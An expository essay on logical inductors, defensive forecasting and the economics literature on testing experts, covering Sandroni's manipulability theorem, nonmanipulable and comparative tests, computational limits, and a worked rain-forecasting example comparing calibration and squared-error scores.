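Demski objects that logical inductors approach classical probability only because their inventors assumed classical logic. The theory lets traders bet on every combination of claims formed with "and", "or" and "not", and it values their holdings only in worlds that respect the classical meanings of these words. According to Demski, an earlier draft achieved the same result with exchange rules that let anyone who owned equal amounts of a claim and its negation trade them in for cash. If the claim cost 50 cents and its negation 45, a trader could buy one share of each for 95 cents and exchange them for a dollar. Such trades push the two prices toward a total of a dollar. Demski concludes that the theory gives no reason to think that a good reasoner should approximate classical probability or classical logic.

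Demski reports that Eisenstat has privately worked out a version based on *intuitionistic logic*, which does not assume the *law of excluded middle*, the principle that either a claim or its negation is true. In that version, the prices of a claim and its negation don't have to add up to 1, but conditioning on the law of excluded middle recovers classical probabilities. Demski gives no proof of these results.

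A change in the payoffs shows how something like this can happen. Suppose a share in a claim pays a dollar only if someone proves the claim, and a share in its negation pays a dollar only if someone refutes it. Now it's possible that neither share ever pays. If both shares cost 60 cents, a bettor can still sell one of each and gain at least 20 cents for certain. But if both cost 30 cents, buying one of each is no longer a sure win, because the bettor might never get anything back. The bettor who trades toward the nearest coherent point would now accept any two prices that add up to a dollar or less. At prices of 30 cents each, a bet that pays a dollar if either share does should cost 60 cents. Someone who assumes that one of the shares will pay can divide each price by 60 cents, which gives a credence of 0.5 for each.

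Demski is therefore right that the coherence comes from the bettors. The fixed point argument requires only that each share be worth between 0 and 1 dollar, and the laws the credences end up obeying depend on which outcomes the bettors can rule out. The convergence result still shows that a forecaster's credences can come to obey those laws without her applying them, because traders who know the laws take money from traders who don't.

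## Whether unexploitable credences show knowledge or rationality

Defensive forecasting casts doubt on the usual view that a good forecasting record is a sign of knowledge, because a forecaster can earn a calibrated record by correcting her own past errors. Economists who study expert testing reached a similar result. A test cannot distinguish real experts from impostors if some method passes it whatever happens.

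### Sandroni's theorem

An informed expert knows the *process*, meaning the probabilities that govern the outcomes, and reports them honestly. An impostor knows only how the test works. Foster and Vohra had shown that an impostor can pass a calibration test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this to a very broad class of tests. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives the theorem two conditions:

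- The test passes the truth. Whatever the process is, someone who reports it passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The test is finite. For every theory that an expert might report, the verdict arrives by some fixed day.

If both hold, an impostor can choose her theory at random so that she passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every sequence of outcomes, where δ is as small as she likes. This probability is over her random draw alone.

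The proof is another use of the minimax theorem:

1. If the impostor knew the process, she could report it and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, by the first condition.
2. Nature might pick the process by lottery, but a lottery over processes is itself a process. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin to decide whether rain will have probability 0.9 every day or 0.3 every day. The probability of rain is then 0.6 on the first day, 0.75 on the second day if the first was wet, and so on. Someone who knew the lottery could report these numbers and pass.
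3. So the impostor has a good reply to every lottery that Nature might use. By the minimax theorem, she also has a single random strategy that does almost as well without knowing the lottery. The finite deadline supplies the continuity that the theorem needs.
4. One thing Nature can do is fix a definite sequence of outcomes. The strategy therefore works on every sequence.

Sometimes an impostor's strategy for passing a test is easy to write down. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes a test in which the expert must give the actual outcomes a higher probability than some benchmark does. If the benchmark is a fair coin and the test lasts ten days, each sequence has a benchmark probability of 1/1024. The impostor picks one sequence at random, gives it probability zero, and gives each of the others 1/1023. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs, so she passes with probability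 1023/1024. An informed expert who knows the coin is fair and reports this is certain to fail, because her probabilities only equal the benchmark's.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, removed the deadline. They call a test future-independent if a rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts so far, not on what the expert would have forecast later. They prove that an impostor can pass any such test that someone forecasting the true probabilities would pass, even if the tester can collect data forever. A tester who receives one forecast a day can run only future-independent tests.

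Vovk classifies Sandroni's result as a form of randomized defensive forecasting. In his version of the game, the forecaster wins if the bettor never detects serious disagreement between forecasts and outcomes, and this is what worries the tester.

### Tests without a final verdict

A tester can avoid the theorem's conclusion by asking for a complete theory on the first day and dropping the deadline. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found the first test of this kind in 2006, using an extra axiom of set theory called the continuum hypothesis. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one without it in *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009).

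Pomatto's slides contain a simple version. Suppose each observation is a white swan or a black swan. Under any theory, the probability that the first n swans are white and a later one is black shrinks to zero as n grows. The tester finds the smallest n for which the expert's theory puts this probability below ε, and rejects the theory if the first n swans are white and a later one is black. An informed expert fails with probability less than ε. An impostor who chooses at random among finitely many theories is certain to fail if the initial run of white swans is longer than the largest n for any of those theories and a black swan then appears.

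The tester may wait forever for a verdict. If every swan is white, the tester never rejects the theory but can never finally accept it either. An impostor can also delay rejection. Suppose she announces that the first black swan is equally likely to arrive on any of the first million days. With ε = 0.05, her n is about 950,000, so the tester can't reject her theory before then. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, prove that for any test that passes the truth and any number of days, an impostor can choose her theory so that she will very probably survive that long. But she needs a different strategy for each number of days, and no single strategy protects her forever.

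How often she would eventually fail depends on how one measures the size of a set of sequences. In the 2009 test, every random strategy fails on all sequences except a *first-category* set, which is small in a topological sense. But such a set can have probability 1. If someone always forecasts 0.5, the sequences on which she is calibrated form a first-category set, yet a fair coin almost surely produces one of them. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any probability distribution over sequences, an impostor can make her theory unlikely to fail on a set of sequences whose probability is as close to 1 as she wants.

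The tester could offer a contract that rewards anyone who passes such a test and fines anyone who fails. If the fine is large enough, an informed expert will accept the contract, and an impostor who judges each strategy by its worst case will refuse it. This result depends on the worst-case assumption, because the contract does not deter someone who sincerely believes a foolish theory. The test passes any true theory with high probability, so that person expects to pass by reporting the theory they believe.

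### Rival experts

Step 2 of Sandroni's proof fails if another expert knows which process Nature drew. In the rain example, the impostor's first forecast is 0.6, which is correct for someone who knows the lottery's odds but not its result. A rival who knows the result forecasts 0.9 or 0.3, and the tester can compare the two experts' forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, give this as the reason that comparing experts reverses the impossibility result.

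Their test multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened, and picks the expert with the larger product. It requires no prior knowledge of the process and reaches any desired reliability within a fixed number of days. An impostor is unlikely to win unless her forecasts are close to the truth on all but a limited number of days. That exception is reasonable, because if only the two rain processes are possible, a forecaster who starts with even odds and updates will soon give nearly the same forecasts as her informed rival, and by then she has learned which process it is.

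Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, use calibration instead. Their *cross-calibration* test compares forecasts with observed frequencies separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one expert keeps giving a 40 percent chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30 percent. The frequency on those occasions can't match both forecasts, so at least one expert fails. An informed expert passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. If an informed expert is present, an impostor is certain to fail except under a first-category set of processes.

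The experts must announce their forecasts simultaneously, because otherwise an impostor could copy the informed one. If no expert is informed, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test can only identify the better of two impostors. An impostor who knows how her rivals will forecast can pass the cross-calibration test. Feinberg and Stewart also have a stricter version, which two impostors can both pass only on a first-category set of outcome sequences. However, it fails some informed experts, and impostors who coordinate their random choices can still beat it.

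### Limits on computing power and on the process

Sandroni's impostor may use unlimited computing time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) considers a forecaster whose time is limited. Like Dawid's adversary, a tester with somewhat more time than the forecaster can run her program and build a sequence in which she considers each outcome no more likely than not. After n days, her program has given this sequence a probability of at most 2<sup>−n</sup>. The tester fails anyone who gave the sequence a probability below ε, but only if it occurs. An informed expert rarely fails, because any sequence she gives a probability below ε does have a probability below ε of occurring. The forecaster whose program the tester ran is certain to fail if Nature follows the sequence for long enough.

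The tester doesn't always need more time than the forecaster. In another of Fortnow and Vohra's tests, the outcomes can spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 15, 5, 3. The tester fails an expert who sees the number and then gives the correct factors a probability below ε. Checking factors is easy, but an impostor who passes on every sequence must be able to find them. Anyone could factor large numbers by drawing possible factors at random with the probabilities she forecasts and checking each draw. About 1/ε draws are enough to find the factors with high probability. A third test requires her to solve any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

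A logical inductor's guarantee doesn't cover the first of these testers, who has more computing time than the forecaster.

The tester may also know something about the process, such as that the outcomes are tosses of one coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Each permitted theory then names one bias and gives the same probability of heads on every toss. An observer who considers every bias equally likely will instead start at 0.5 and move toward the observed frequency. Pomatto proves that a good finite test exists if and only if some average of the permitted theories, like this observer's opinion, is far from every one of them. The test can require experts to give the outcomes a higher probability than the observer does. If experts may also report mixtures of biases, the observer's opinion becomes a permitted theory and the test no longer works.

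Restricting the theories in this way can make the expert unnecessary. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who knew that the process came from such a simple family could infer it from the data. They also give an example in which excluding only the theories close to a particular one lets the tester catch impostors, but not infer the process without help. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test for theories whose parameters an expert can learn from data. The expert names a date by which she will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An impostor can't manipulate this test, but it also depends on restricting the theories.

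### An informed and an ignorant forecaster

Suppose rain has probability 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, independently of past weather. One forecaster knows this. Another knows nothing and posts the previous day's outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), starting with 0. A third posts 0.5 every day, so the table leaves her out. It covers ten days on which it rained as often as the probabilities suggest.

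| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knows the process | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Repeats the last outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It rained on five days, and each forecaster's probabilities add up to 5. All three are therefore perfectly calibrated on the simplest test, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency.

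A finer test groups the days by forecast. The *calibration score*, as Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, define it, is the average squared distance between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The average squared error equals this score plus the variance of the outcomes within the groups:

| Forecaster | Average forecast minus frequency | Calibration score | Variance within groups | Average squared error |
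|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the process | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Posts 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Repeats the last outcome | 0 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

The finer test catches the forecaster who repeats the last outcome, since it rained on only two of the five days when she was certain of rain. It doesn't catch the forecaster who always posts 0.5. A calibration test can catch her only if the tester groups the days by something other than the forecasts, such as by odd and even days. It rained on four of the five odd days and one of the five even days.

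Squared error separates all three forecasters, but only when their scores are compared with each other. A fixed passing mark, such as a score below 0.2, would work here but not for every process. If the process were a fair coin, even someone who knew this would expect to score 0.25 and would fail. Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that an informed forecaster will probably pass whatever the process is, so this test is no counterexample. The tester could instead compare each forecaster's score with the score she would expect if her forecasts were correct, which is the average of p(1 − p), where p is her forecast for each day. An informed forecaster would pass this test on any process, given enough days. But the forecaster who posts 0.5 every day also passes, because her actual and expected scores are both 0.25, and defensive forecasters can pass it in general.

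Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison does better. The informed forecaster gave the ten outcomes a probability of 0.8<sup>8</sup> × 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.0067, and the one who posts 0.5 gave them about 0.00098. The ratio after ten days is about 7, which is weak evidence, but it would exceed 200 million if the same frequencies continued for 100 days. The forecaster who repeats the last outcome is ruled out after the first day, because she gave rain a probability of 0 and it rained.

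### The defenders' answer

Perdomo and Recht don't claim that a defensive forecaster foresees anything. They separate the calculation from the assumption that makes it relevant to the future. Anyone can compute a basketball player's past free-throw success rate, but the past shots don't show that the next one will be similar. In their view, a prediction is good relative to a stated evaluation, and if someone can do almost perfectly by repeating the last outcome, the evaluation is at fault.

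Vovk and his co-authors say that calibration is necessary but far from sufficient for good forecasts, so they also let the bettor use side information. Against a bettor who tracks odd and even days separately, a defensive forecaster's forecasts will in the long run average close to 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, even though nobody told her the process.

She and the informed forecaster would still differ before she had any data and after a change that the informed forecaster knew about in advance. If the pattern were due to reverse on day 1,001, the informed forecaster would post 0.2 that morning and the defensive one would post about 0.8. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that strategic forecasts in general need only have the properties that the test checks, and may be far from the true probabilities in other respects. Whether that matters depends on the forecaster's purpose, but it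 matters a great deal to a tester who wants to find out whether she knows something the tester doesn't.

### From unexploitable to rational

Credences aren't rational just because a known betting policy can't exploit them. Someone who has noticed that odd days are wetter, and still forecasts a repeat of the last outcome, is ignoring her evidence even if the only bettor she faces can't profit from it.

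A forecaster can also be informed and rational without posting an unexploitable credence. Suppose the earlier bettor, who buys four shares at any price, buys them on rain on odd days. If a forecaster who knows the process posts 0.8, the bettor gains 80 cents if it rains and loses 3.20 dollars if it stays dry. She expects to break even, but her credence is unsafe because the bettor can gain. The only safe credence is 1, which is wrong on one odd day in five and has an expected squared error of 0.20 instead of 0.16. She has no reason to change her mind about the weather, though she may have a reason to post a different price.

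Unexploitable credences are stronger evidence of knowledge or rationality when the forecaster has to withstand more bettors over a longer time. Logical inductors must withstand every efficient trader, so they can't forever miss a pattern that would let such a trader make unlimited profits at bounded risk. Eventually picking up such patterns is a substantial part of what people mean by learning from experience. But two logical inductors can settle on 0.3 and 0.9 for the same undecidable claim, and either can give absurd credences for any finite number of days. A person who had to act on one of those days would need some other reason to trust the credences. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures a portion of good reasoning.
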